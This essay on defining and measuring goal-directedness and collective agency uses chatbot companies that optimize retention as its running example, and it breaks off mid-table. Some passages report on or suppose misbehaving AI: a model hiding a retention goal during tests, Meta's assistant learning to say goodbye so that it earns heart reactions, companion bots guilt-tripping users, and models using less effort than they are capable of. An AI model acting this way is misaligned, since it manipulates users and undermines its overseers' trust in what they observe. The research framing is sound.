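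In the formal version, a variable is a final goal for a decision if two conditions hold. The policy must still respond to changes in the variable's mechanism after the experimenter has cut the variable's links to everything it affects. It must also stop responding once the experimenter has cut the decision's links to everything the decision affects. The second condition excludes things that respond to their surroundings for no purpose, such as asphalt, which would soften in hot weather even if its softness affected nothing.

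*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses a similar experiment to define intention. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Bob therefore intended to get the money, and the car's destruction was a side effect, even if he knew it would burn.

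### A flattering version and a candid one

An invented example shows how the test applies to a chatbot company. The company has a flattering version and a candid version of its model. In an A/B test, 42% of the users who get the flattering version come back the following week, compared with 41% of those who get the candid one, and the company releases the flattering version. (A difference of one point is hard to detect. A test with the usual error rates would need about 38,000 users in each group, so a small company might have picked either version by chance.)

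After some months, users tire of flattery. The share who return to the flattering version falls to 38%, while the candid version would still bring back 41%. The released weights keep producing flattery because nothing in them depends on how many people return. At the next launch decision, the company tests both versions again and picks the candid one. The change in retention therefore alters the launch decision but not the weights, just as rewiring the heater would have led the designers, but not the thermostat, to adapt.

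The launch decision passes the adaptation test even if nobody gives it much thought. Kenton and colleagues analyze a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs based on past results. Their method classifies the algorithm's choice as a decision and the payoff as its goal. Slingshot's rule for choosing prompts works similarly. On Dennett's account, the loop that applies this rule has about as much desire as a thermostat. But the loop passes the adaptation test because it measures how each prompt affects retention, whereas a thermostat fails because it runs without testing what its heater does. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of anything like a mind.

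A pipeline can also fail to adapt because it has nothing better to choose. If the company has deleted the candid version and tests only new kinds of flattery, it will keep releasing flattery even as its return rate falls. Training has the same limitation. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small language models that learned a puzzle game from 9 million example games and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the models more decisive about abandoning a familiar action when the evidence justified it, but only if they already sometimes tried the right alternative.

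Different parts of the same pipeline may adapt to different things. Suppose the company trains its model on thumbs-up ratings but decides whether to launch it based on how often users return. If users return less often to a flattering version but still press thumbs-up when it praises them, another round of training would make the model more flattering, and the launch test would reject it.

A training process can adapt to users' behavior even if its reward never includes that behavior. Content recommenders, for example, might push users toward extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues consider a proposal to reward the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. They reply that if the company fits these predictions to past clicks, the predictions already reflect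 how people respond to recommended content. A change in that response would alter the predictions and then the recommender's policy, so the system would still be influencing users in a goal-directed way. Meta's predictors of whether a user will send another message also come from past behavior. If users tired of flattery, Meta's training would respond only after the team refitted the predictors.

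The experiment Ward and colleagues propose can show what the invented company intended when it released the flattering version. Suppose the candid version were also guaranteed to bring back 42%. If the company would then have been just as willing to release it, the company flattered people to bring them back. If it would still have preferred flattery, it had another reason, such as better reviews. Flattery may also leave users with an inflated opinion of their own ideas. If they would have that opinion whichever version they used, the company would still choose by return rate, so the opinion is a side effect, like Alice's car. The company may still be to blame for a harm it foresaw but didn't aim at.

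### Cutting retention off from revenue

The company's response to its users' change of taste doesn't show whether it wants retention or only the money that retention brings. If a government bought access for the whole population at a flat price for ten years, revenue would no longer depend on whether people came back. We could then test what the company wants by varying which version has the higher return rate and seeing whether the company still releases whichever version has the higher rate.

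If the releases follow retention, then retention is a final goal for the company, at least among the things in the diagram. If they follow something else, such as running costs, retention was a means to another goal. A company that wanted only profit might prefer the version at 38%, because it would have fewer users to serve.

The experimenter would have to wait before drawing a conclusion. In the first months of the contract, the staff would probably keep applying the old launch criteria because nobody had rewritten them. A mouse can repeat its trial hundreds of times until its behavior settles, but a company may sign only one such contract and change its management before it has finished adjusting.

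If the product team's bonuses still depend on return rates, the team will keep pushing for the version that brings more people back, even though retention no longer raises the company's revenue. To learn whether the team values retention for its own sake, someone would also have to stop tying its pay to retention.

The answer also depends on what the analyst includes in the diagram, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory that builds it, and a reading that is either correct or not. With all three in the diagram, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the reading is left out, the thermometer itself becomes the goal, and if the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. Someone whose diagram of a chatbot company stops at retention can't discover that the company wants revenue.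 Someone who leaves out the launch decision will find that the choice of weights responds to return rates, and may conclude that the model is the agent. The composite system passes the adaptation test, but so does any other set of parts that includes the launch decision and its test results, so the test doesn't determine where the agent's boundary lies.

### Frozen weights that still adapt

Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2022 about policies that stay the same after training. A language model's weights also stay the same after release, but its behaviour can still change because its replies depend on everything in the conversation, which can include information that an action has stopped working.

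*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) compared people and language models on a task in which the correct responses reverse without warning. Both got the first item after the reversal wrong, then switched their responses to the other items, including those they had not yet seen under the new rule. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models outscored human participants on a gambling task that requires learning from wins and losses.

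Some models adapt poorly when rewards change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, on a choice between two slot machines. After trial 50, the better machine became the worse one. Centaur's shift to the other machine was weak, varied greatly, and in some runs did not occur. Whether a particular model adapts therefore has to be tested by experiment.

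Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a link-cutting experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a grid toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, so it had mostly treated the key as a means. But the key still had some pull on its moves, as 75% of the wrong ones went toward it. On another grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

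A chatbot's flattery could involve a similar mixture. A model that can read its past conversations with a user may detect that the user complained about empty praise and started visiting less often. If it then becomes more candid, it has adapted without any change to its weights, but it may only be doing what the user asked.

### What a model that wanted its users back would do

A model with its own goal of retention would change its replies when it learned that they affected retention differently, without waiting for the company to retrain it. A researcher could take a flattering model, leave its weights alone, and give it different information about a user. The predictions depend on why it flatters:

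| What the model learns | If it wants the user to return | If it wants approval now | If it flatters by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user enjoys flattery but returns less often after it | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The user dislikes flattery but returns more often after it | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| The user enjoys flattery and will return whatever the model writes | Has no reason to continue | Continues | Continues |

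Obedience could produce the same results as a retention goal. A model told that flattery drives users away may infer that the company wants them back and adjust its replies to please the company. The researcher would need another condition, in which the company says it doesn't want the user to return. An obedient model would stop trying to bring the user back, while a model with its own retention goal would continue if it thought it could. The second model might also conceal its goal because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with misaligned goals can behave well in a test when doing so is useful to it.

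The closest published experiment concerns goals other than retention. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted the others with 94% accuracy. The models then did writing tasks framed as competitions. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked high and another for an outcome it ranked low.

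Judges who didn't know about the outcomes preferred the entry written for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could vary the quality of their work. In a separate comparison where both entries had the same outcome at stake, judges preferred the one written after an explicit appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor.

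These results are evidence against assuming that a model will work toward whatever it says it prefers, and they make it a little less likely that today's models have hidden goals that shape everything they write. They are weaker evidence about retention, because Zhou and Ackerman tested only goals that appeared in a model's choices between outcomes. If training on users' reactions gave a model a tendency to keep people talking, that tendency might appear in its conversations but not in those choices.

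*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides a checklist for detecting behavior that keeps people talking, including making users feel guilty for being away and inviting them back for no particular task. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average. But people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to send or receive such messages. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment that put manipulative farewells into a controlled chat to measure their effect on engagement. Because the experimenters supplied the tactics, the effect on users isn't evidence of what a chatbot aims at. To identify a goal, researchers would have to change whether a tactic works and see whether the model still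 uses it.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer, but a company might follow return rates in most of its decisions and ignore them in others. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its observed behavior. They compare two kinds of explanation. A device follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn when there is a wall in front", while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

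P(agent | behavior) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_device is the same average over all the fixed rules. Orseau and colleagues compared the two for a triangle moving around a grid with colored balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, so the probability that it was an agent was 0.999. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation was far more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a fixed rule would have been unlikely to get it there.

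MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They imagine an imperfect pursuer of the goal, which chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. They pick the β that best fits the system's behavior. For a single decision with n options, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is then

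MEG = average of [ln P_β(option chosen) − ln(1/n)]

The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the terms for each decision. Suppose a mouse can go in one of two directions. If it always goes toward the cheese, it scores ln 2, or 0.69. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19. If it moves at random, it scores 0.

The company in the earlier example made 100 launch decisions and chose the version with the better return rate in 94 of them. If each decision was between two versions, the company scores 0.47 per decision for the goal of retention. It also chose its staff's favorite in 78 cases, which gives a score of 0.17 for the goal of pleasing the staff. That second score is above zero only because the staff's favorite was usually also the version with the better return rate.

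Orseau's method has a related difficulty with launch decisions, because "it wants retention" and "it releases whichever version has the higher number on the dashboard" are about equally simple and predict the same releases. The method's probability that the system is an agent would therefore stay near one half. Orseau and colleagues regard the thermostat as a borderline case for this reason. Kenton and colleagues object that the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent.

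MEG can't readily separate retention from revenue either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. So if launches affect revenue only by affecting who comes back, a company that cares solely about revenue will score at least as high for retention. Only a situation where retention no longer drives revenue, like the flat-price contract, could separate the two.

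MacDermott and colleagues see disadvantages in the adaptation test too. An analyst can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in only one of the drawings. MEG doesn't need that distinction, and it measures goal-directedness by degree. But it describes behavior only in the situations where someone measured it, and the result depends on which outcomes the analyst chooses. Almost any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would be pointless. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize behavioral measures more generally. As Arghal and colleagues summarize their argument, these measures fail when goals are coarse or underspecified and when several agents are involved, as is the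 case in most companies.

### How hard language models try

A system may pursue a goal badly because it lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure only the second. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

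Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15.0 cm on average, the model's full ability would give 17.4 cm, and it reaches 16.8 cm. Its GD is (16.8 − 15.0) ÷ (17.4 − 15.0), or 0.75, whereas a less able model that used its full ability would score 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's full ability by testing each skill separately and simulating how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In one task, the models had to find and stack the two tallest of three to five blocks. In others, they had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

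Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

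Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. The method also measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given the models other goals, such as keeping answers short, which could compete with careful measurement. A low score could therefore come from a hidden goal or from carelessness. The method would be more directly useful if a company wrote "get the user to come back tomorrow" into its system prompt. The released model might then switch tactics with each user whenever a tactic stopped working, and GD would measure how much of its ability it used to pursue the company's goal.

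## When several decision-makers can be modelled as one

The adaptation test shows that something in a chatbot company responds to return rates. But any set of parts that includes the launch decision passes the test, so it can't establish whether the model, the pipeline and the company should be treated as one system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes counting a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one rational decision-maker in place of the group, correctly predicts what the group does, including after someone changes its circumstances.

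Like Dennett, whom they cite, they look only at behavior and don't ask whether the members share intentions or understand each other. They add a mathematical test of whether the simpler description is accurate. Shared goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to pass it.

### A detailed model and a simple one

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one that has more variables. Here the detailed model is a causal diagram of the kind that Kenton and colleagues used, with a mechanism variable for each item. Several of these mechanisms may be the policies of different decision-makers.

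To compare the detailed and simple models, a researcher first specifies which detailed variables each simple variable stands for. Some detailed variables can be left out, but none can belong to more than one simple variable. The researcher then needs a rule for translating outcomes, which might reduce the wording of a thousand replies to "flattering" or "candid". A second rule translates changes in mechanisms, and might express new habits among individual users as a new return rate for each version.

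The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if two ways of making a prediction always agree. The researcher can make a change in the detailed model, let every decision-maker settle on a policy, and translate the outcome. Or the researcher can translate the change first and work out what the single decision-maker would do:

translation of (detailed outcome after change y) = simple outcome after (translation of y)

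The outcomes here are probability distributions. The equation has to hold for every change the translation covers, and when nobody changes anything. In a strong abstraction, every possible change in the simple model corresponds to at least one possible change in the detailed model.

"Rational" usually means that a decision-maker plays a best response: no other policy would give it a higher expected utility, given the other decision-makers' policies and how everything else works. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the decision-maker's goal. When all the decision-makers play best responses to each other, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

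Without some further restriction, everything would be an agent. Suppose we ascribe to a rock a utility of 5 whatever happens. Lying still is then a best response, because nothing else the rock could do would give it more. This ascription yields no false predictions because, much like the desires of Dennett's lectern, it yields no predictions at all. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

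That condition excludes the rock, but it still allows some systems whose utility function rates every outcome the same. A company that switched versions for no reason whenever its users' habits changed would meet the condition, and each switch would be a best response under such a function. Anyone who calls a company an agent should therefore name a goal under which some of its possible choices would be mistakes.

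### The actor and the critic

In actor-critic methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. In the one-step version, the actor picks an action a, which influences a state s, which in turn determines a reward r. The actor maximizes the critic's prediction, Q(a), and the critic minimizes its squared error, (r − Q(a))².

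Neither component maximizes the reward r, yet the pair seems to pursue it. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that this was a problem for causal diagrams of incentives. A reasonable-looking diagram that treated only the critic as an agent implied that the system had no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although in practice it plainly tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct diagram has two agents. They also drew a coarser diagram in which one agent pursues the reward, and called it accurate, but did not prove that it was a legitimate simplification. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is, for a case with two actions and two states, in their Proposition 17.

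An invented chatbot can supply the numbers. The actor chooses between a flattering and a candid reply, the user leaves either pleased or not pleased, and the reward is 1 if the user comes back. Suppose flattery pleases 80% of users and candor pleases 60%. Pleased users return with probability 0.45 and the rest with probability 0.35. An accurate critic then predicts:

- flattery: 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.43
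- candor: 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.41

The actor flatters. If users tire of flattery and it pleases only 40% of them, the critic's prediction for flattery falls to 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.39, and the actor switches to candor.

The simple model has no critic. Its one decision-maker knows how replies affect users and picks the reply most likely to bring them back. It compares the same two numbers as the actor does, so it makes the same choice whatever the probabilities are. The proof consists of checking this for every change the translation covers.

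The critic makes the pair responsive to users' tastes. If someone held its predictions fixed, a change in those tastes would not affect the actor. But the critic can't reply to anyone itself. A chatbot company divides the work between its model and its A/B tests in much the same way.

The simple model doesn't include the critic, so the translation doesn't cover changes to the critic. If someone fixed the critic's prediction for flattery at 0.5 regardless of the evidence, the actor would keep flattering users who had tired of it, and it would be wrong to describe the pair as one agent pursuing the reward.

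### A model trained on a predicted satisfaction score

Suppose a company trains its model to give answers with a high predicted satisfaction score. Its analysts fit that score to records of which users came back, and their manager judges them only on its accuracy. The model then corresponds to the actor and the analysts to the critic. If the analysts refit the score whenever users change, and the company retrains the model each time, the two together will settle on whichever style brings people back. The pair would then have retention as its goal, even though neither part has that goal alone. This is an inference from the actor-critic result, as Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss satisfaction scores or chatbot companies.

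The comparison is weakest for the analysts, because real analysts may already want retention. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) say openly in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that they want it. At Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends and fictional characters, they trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether a user kept talking. The chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

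At Meta, the goal of retaining users influenced the choice of training score. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the company's assistant on the predicted probability that a user would react to an answer with a heart. They chose hearts partly because hearts were more closely associated than thumbs-up ratings with a user being active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day answers that received a heart went with 8% higher odds of being active that week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

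When analysts want retention, a model of the pair as one agent may still predict correctly, but some of the people involved already had the goal in that model. To tell whether analysts want retention or only accuracy, we could look for cases where the two conflict. If a distorted score would bring more users back, analysts who want retention would distort it, while those who care only about accuracy would still supply an honest one.

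Slingshot's later work on Ash comes close to such a case. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a model to predict 39 user behaviors, including whether the user would return within a given number of days. They used the predictions to choose among candidate replies in simulated conversations, and a separately trained model estimated the effect on retention. (When they checked these estimates against 16 live experiments, the direction was right in 86% of the comparisons where both showed a significant change.)

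In the actor-critic proof, the actor does best by following the critic's honest prediction of the reward. At Slingshot, the closest equivalent was choosing replies only by how likely the user was predicted to return, which raised estimated retention by just 0.78 percentage points. A mix of 26 signals, including whether users expressed appreciation, raised it more than twice as much, using weights chosen by the staff. The return predictions barely differed between candidate replies, presumably because a single reply rarely decides whether someone comes back days later.

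Slingshot's researchers wanted more than retention. One weighting of the signals had the highest estimated retention of any they screened, partly because it penalized long messages from users, but it also led users to disclose less. The researchers favored the 26-signal mix, which they describe as a constraint on how the chatbot may raise retention. A single agent that wanted only retention would have chosen the weighting with the highest estimate, so a one-agent model of Slingshot needs a goal that also covers users' welfare. A live test later confirmed that a model trained with such a mix retained more users.

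The comparison with a critic also fails if the score measures the wrong relationship. The critic in the proof measures what each action would cause, whereas a score fitted to past visits may measure only which users tend to return. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Netflix, gives clickbait as an example. Highly engaged users may be more likely to stay, but a change that just gets people to click on more clickbait won't keep them. A model trained on such a score would raise the score without raising retention.

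An accurate score can stop working when a company trains a model on it. Han and colleagues computed an average score for each of ten versions of their model, none trained directly on hearts, and these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. When they gave the score a large weight in training, users left 28% more hearts, but the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model had begun to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. An agent that wanted to keep its users would be unlikely to do that. Training also included separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which together had more than three times as much weight as the hearts score even in this version.

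The pair would behave like a single agent again only if the analysts noticed the problem and corrected the score. The framework describes groups after everyone has settled on a policy and leaves out how they get there. Jørgensen and colleagues note that when several learners adjust to each other, they can cycle without ever settling. A company that revises its score and its model every few weeks may spend much of its time between settled policies.

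### Teams that share a goal

The actor and the critic act as one agent even though their goals differ. Two decision-makers can also have exactly the same goal and not act as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1. Both players receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ.

Suppose a company's training team and app team both want to increase retention. A flattering model in an app for casual chat raises it by one point, a candid model in an app for serious work raises it by two, and a mismatch gains nothing. If the company already has the flattering model and the casual app, neither team can raise retention by changing its own part alone, but a single agent in charge of both would change them together. The two-team description of the company therefore has two stable outcomes while the single-agent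 description has only one, so the second isn't an abstraction of the first.

The result changes if each player assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first-mover rationality. Both players then choose 1, and the one-agent model is correct. This seems to imply that two companies that want retention equally strongly could differ in whether they act as one agent, depending on whether their teams plan together.

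### Parts that respond to nothing

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that parts that respond to nothing cannot make up a non-trivial agent (Proposition 16), which can rule out a collective agent. The result requires each part's policy to stay the same however the rest of the system works. The simple model must also be a strong abstraction, and its description of what the group observes must not merge observations that differ in the detailed model.

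To see why it holds, take any two sets of circumstances in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, someone could bring about both in the detailed model. The parts follow the same policies in both, so the group reacts to each observation in the same way. The translation never merges different observations, so the single decision-maker must also react in the same way in both, which makes it a trivial agent.

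If the simple model merges observations that the real system distinguishes, a fixed policy can seem to change. For example, a chatbot might always flatter new users and always be candid with established ones. If an advertising campaign raises the share of new users from 50% to 80%, the chatbot goes from flattering half the time to flattering 80% of the time. A simple model that doesn't distinguish new users from established ones would show the policy shifting toward flattery, although no part of the system had changed its policy. The same error can arise if the simple model leaves out an input that the parts use.

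The result has consequences for launch procedures, although these are inferences that go beyond the paper. Slingshot's rule for choosing Ash's prompts by next-day retention never changes. If a researcher's simple model includes the test results as something the company observes, the rule is a fixed part of the pipeline, and a pipeline made up entirely of fixed parts is not a non-trivial agent. But if the researcher leaves the test results out and treats testing as the way the company arrives at its policy, the same pipeline responds to users' tastes and may qualify as one.

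Kenton and colleagues treat repeated trials in the second way. They count what the mouse learns from earlier trials as part of how it forms its policy, not as something it observes in the current trial. Both ways of drawing the pipeline are defensible, so anyone who claims that a launch procedure is or isn't an agent has to say how they treated the tests.

The converse of the proposition doesn't hold. If an analyst refits the satisfaction score when users change, the proposition no longer applies to the company, but one responsive part doesn't make the whole company an agent.

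### Five countries and a thousand citizens

A real group will rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated groups matched one. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and suffer from the world total. The researchers then reduced some citizens' desire for pollution, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium among all the voters.

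In the simple model, each country is one agent with preferences of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers used 1,000 simulated changes to train a neural network to translate the citizens' new preferences into new preferences for the countries. They tested the resulting predictions on 500 more changes and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

They tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. The errors in the table are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

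| Voting rule | Change in error | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The first result was predictable because the sum of the citizens' preferences has the same mathematical form as each citizen's preferences. Under this rule, a country is exactly an agent of the assumed kind, and the remaining error comes from estimation. The median result is more informative because it was not guaranteed. Under a random dictator, the country has no stable preferences for a model to find. Most of the error probably comes from the random choice of dictator, since even the baseline does almost four times worse than under the other rules.

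The reductions in error are weaker evidence of agency than they appear, because the simple model was very flexible. In equilibrium, a country's pollution q depends on the world total Q as follows:

q = α ÷ 2 − δ × Q

α measures how much the country gains from polluting and δ how much it minds the world total, both relative to how quickly its returns diminish. The researchers estimated δ once for each country but let the network set a new α after every change. Any five pollution levels will fit the equation exactly if each country's α is 2 × (q + δ × Q), so assuming that countries are rational ruled out almost nothing. A network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done as well, but the researchers compared theirs only with a constant guess. The median result does show that citizens' preferences determine the outcome in a regular way. A collective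 agent must have this regularity, but other systems can have it too.

By analogy, a company that decides on launches by combining many people's judgments in a stable way should be easier to model as one agent than a company where the decision depends on which executive is in charge that week. This is also an inference, since the simulated countries had no launch procedures.

### What a company would have to disclose

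Jørgensen and colleagues do not test their method on a firm. To apply it to a chatbot company, a researcher would need a detailed record of each release, including the rewards used in training, the data behind any satisfaction score, the versions the company considered, the test results and who made the decision. The record would also have to cover changes in what brings users back that the company knew about and had time to adjust to. Without such changes, the researcher could check only whether the one-agent model fits ordinary conditions.

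Getting enough cases would also be a problem. At 100 launch decisions a year, a company would take 15 years to match the number in the voting simulation. A researcher would need far fewer if they fixed the company's goal as retention in advance, because there would be much less to estimate. This would also be a stricter test than the simulation, where the countries' goals could shift to fit each outcome. The researcher should then compare the one-agent model with serious alternatives, such as a model in which the company follows its staff's taste or one based on what its executives are known to want.

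Some companies do keep records of this kind. Netflix runs thousands of A/B tests a year, and Chou and colleagues used 123 past tests to estimate how much different rules for deciding what to launch would have raised the company's "north star" metric, a long-term outcome such as retention or revenue. To avoid crediting a rule for lucky results, they used some of the users in each test to pick the winner and the others to measure its effect. Netflix adopted a new rule that they estimated would increase the total gain by 33%, although the p-values, between 0.07 and 0.09, fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

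The launch rule at Netflix is therefore not a fixed part in the sense of Proposition 16, because people replaced it when they expected another rule to serve the long-term metric better. But those people were openly trying to raise that metric, and the engineers who build Netflix's recommendations have a similar aim. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model trained on several rewards. The model's stated objective is long-term value to members, which the paper treats as a proxy for satisfaction and retention. A one-agent model of Netflix might predict its launches very well without revealing any goal that its staff didn't already have.

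A company whose analysts really did work only for accuracy would provide better evidence. If its users' tastes changed and its releases still followed the rate at which users came back, without any manager asking for that, retention would be a goal of the group but not of any of its members.

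## What an organization needs in order to be an agent

For a company to want retention when none of its employees do, it must be able to form its own goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who set out an influential theory of group agency in a 2011 book, think that many organizations can. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has representations of how things are, which serve as its beliefs, motivations, which represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings to get what it wants, based on what it believes. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen.

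Dennett and Tollefsen hold that a system is an agent if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as one. For List, good predictions are only evidence that the system meets the three conditions for agency. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) compares this evidence to a driving license, which indicates that a person can drive but isn't the ability itself. On List's theory, anyone who calls a chatbot company an agent should be able to say what in the company functions as a belief and what functions as a desire.

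### A sunflower, a robot and a rescue

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, argues that an agent needs purposive flexibility, the ability to pursue a goal by different means in different circumstances. His example is a robot whose only goal is to stand fallen objects upright on a table. When it finds a bottle on its side, it adjusts its approach and grip to the bottle's size, shape and distance. A sunflower reliably turns toward the sun, but Pettit denies that it is an agent because the changes it copes with are too slight.

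People who act together often have no procedures, as a group, for working out what to do when circumstances change. Suppose strangers on a beach form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff instead. An observer could only guess what the individuals might have thought of. The same is true of programmers from several companies who meet in an online forum and spend a weekend fixing a bug together. A company does have such procedures, and they keep operating when staff leave.

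Pettit adds that the members of a group agent must play their parts knowingly, though not necessarily willingly, whereas ants contribute to their colony more or less automatically. An employee who hates a new version of a chatbot but prepares its launch to keep her job is still a member of the group agent that launches it. Users who press thumbs-up may help train the next version, but many don't foresee that, and Pettit would hardly count those users as members.

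The members also need a voice to follow, which is Pettit's term for whatever settles the group's goals and beliefs, so that they know how to act in its name. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that either one spokesperson or a majority vote could provide it. But a group that simply obeys one person may just be that person with many helpers, rather than a separate agent.

A group that can speak through an authorized procedure can also commit itself. When a company announces a policy this way, the announcement creates the intention, so if the company then acts otherwise, it can't claim, as a person could, that it was mistaken about what it intended.

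The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that every corporation has an "internal decision structure", made up of its organizational chart and its rules for making corporate decisions. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that this structure combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. We can then also describe the same events as something the corporation did intentionally. For example, a company has released a new model if an engineer deploys it after the responsible manager has approved it, but not if an intruder deploys it with a stolen password, even though the same software reaches the same users.

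French's account settles which acts are the company's, but not whether the company's beliefs and goals could differ from those of the people inside it.

### Three reviewers and one launch

Suppose a chatbot company has a launch committee of three reviewers. Its rule is to launch a new version if users like it and it is safe, and otherwise to hold it back. The reviewers judge a version as follows:

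| | Users like it | It is safe | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
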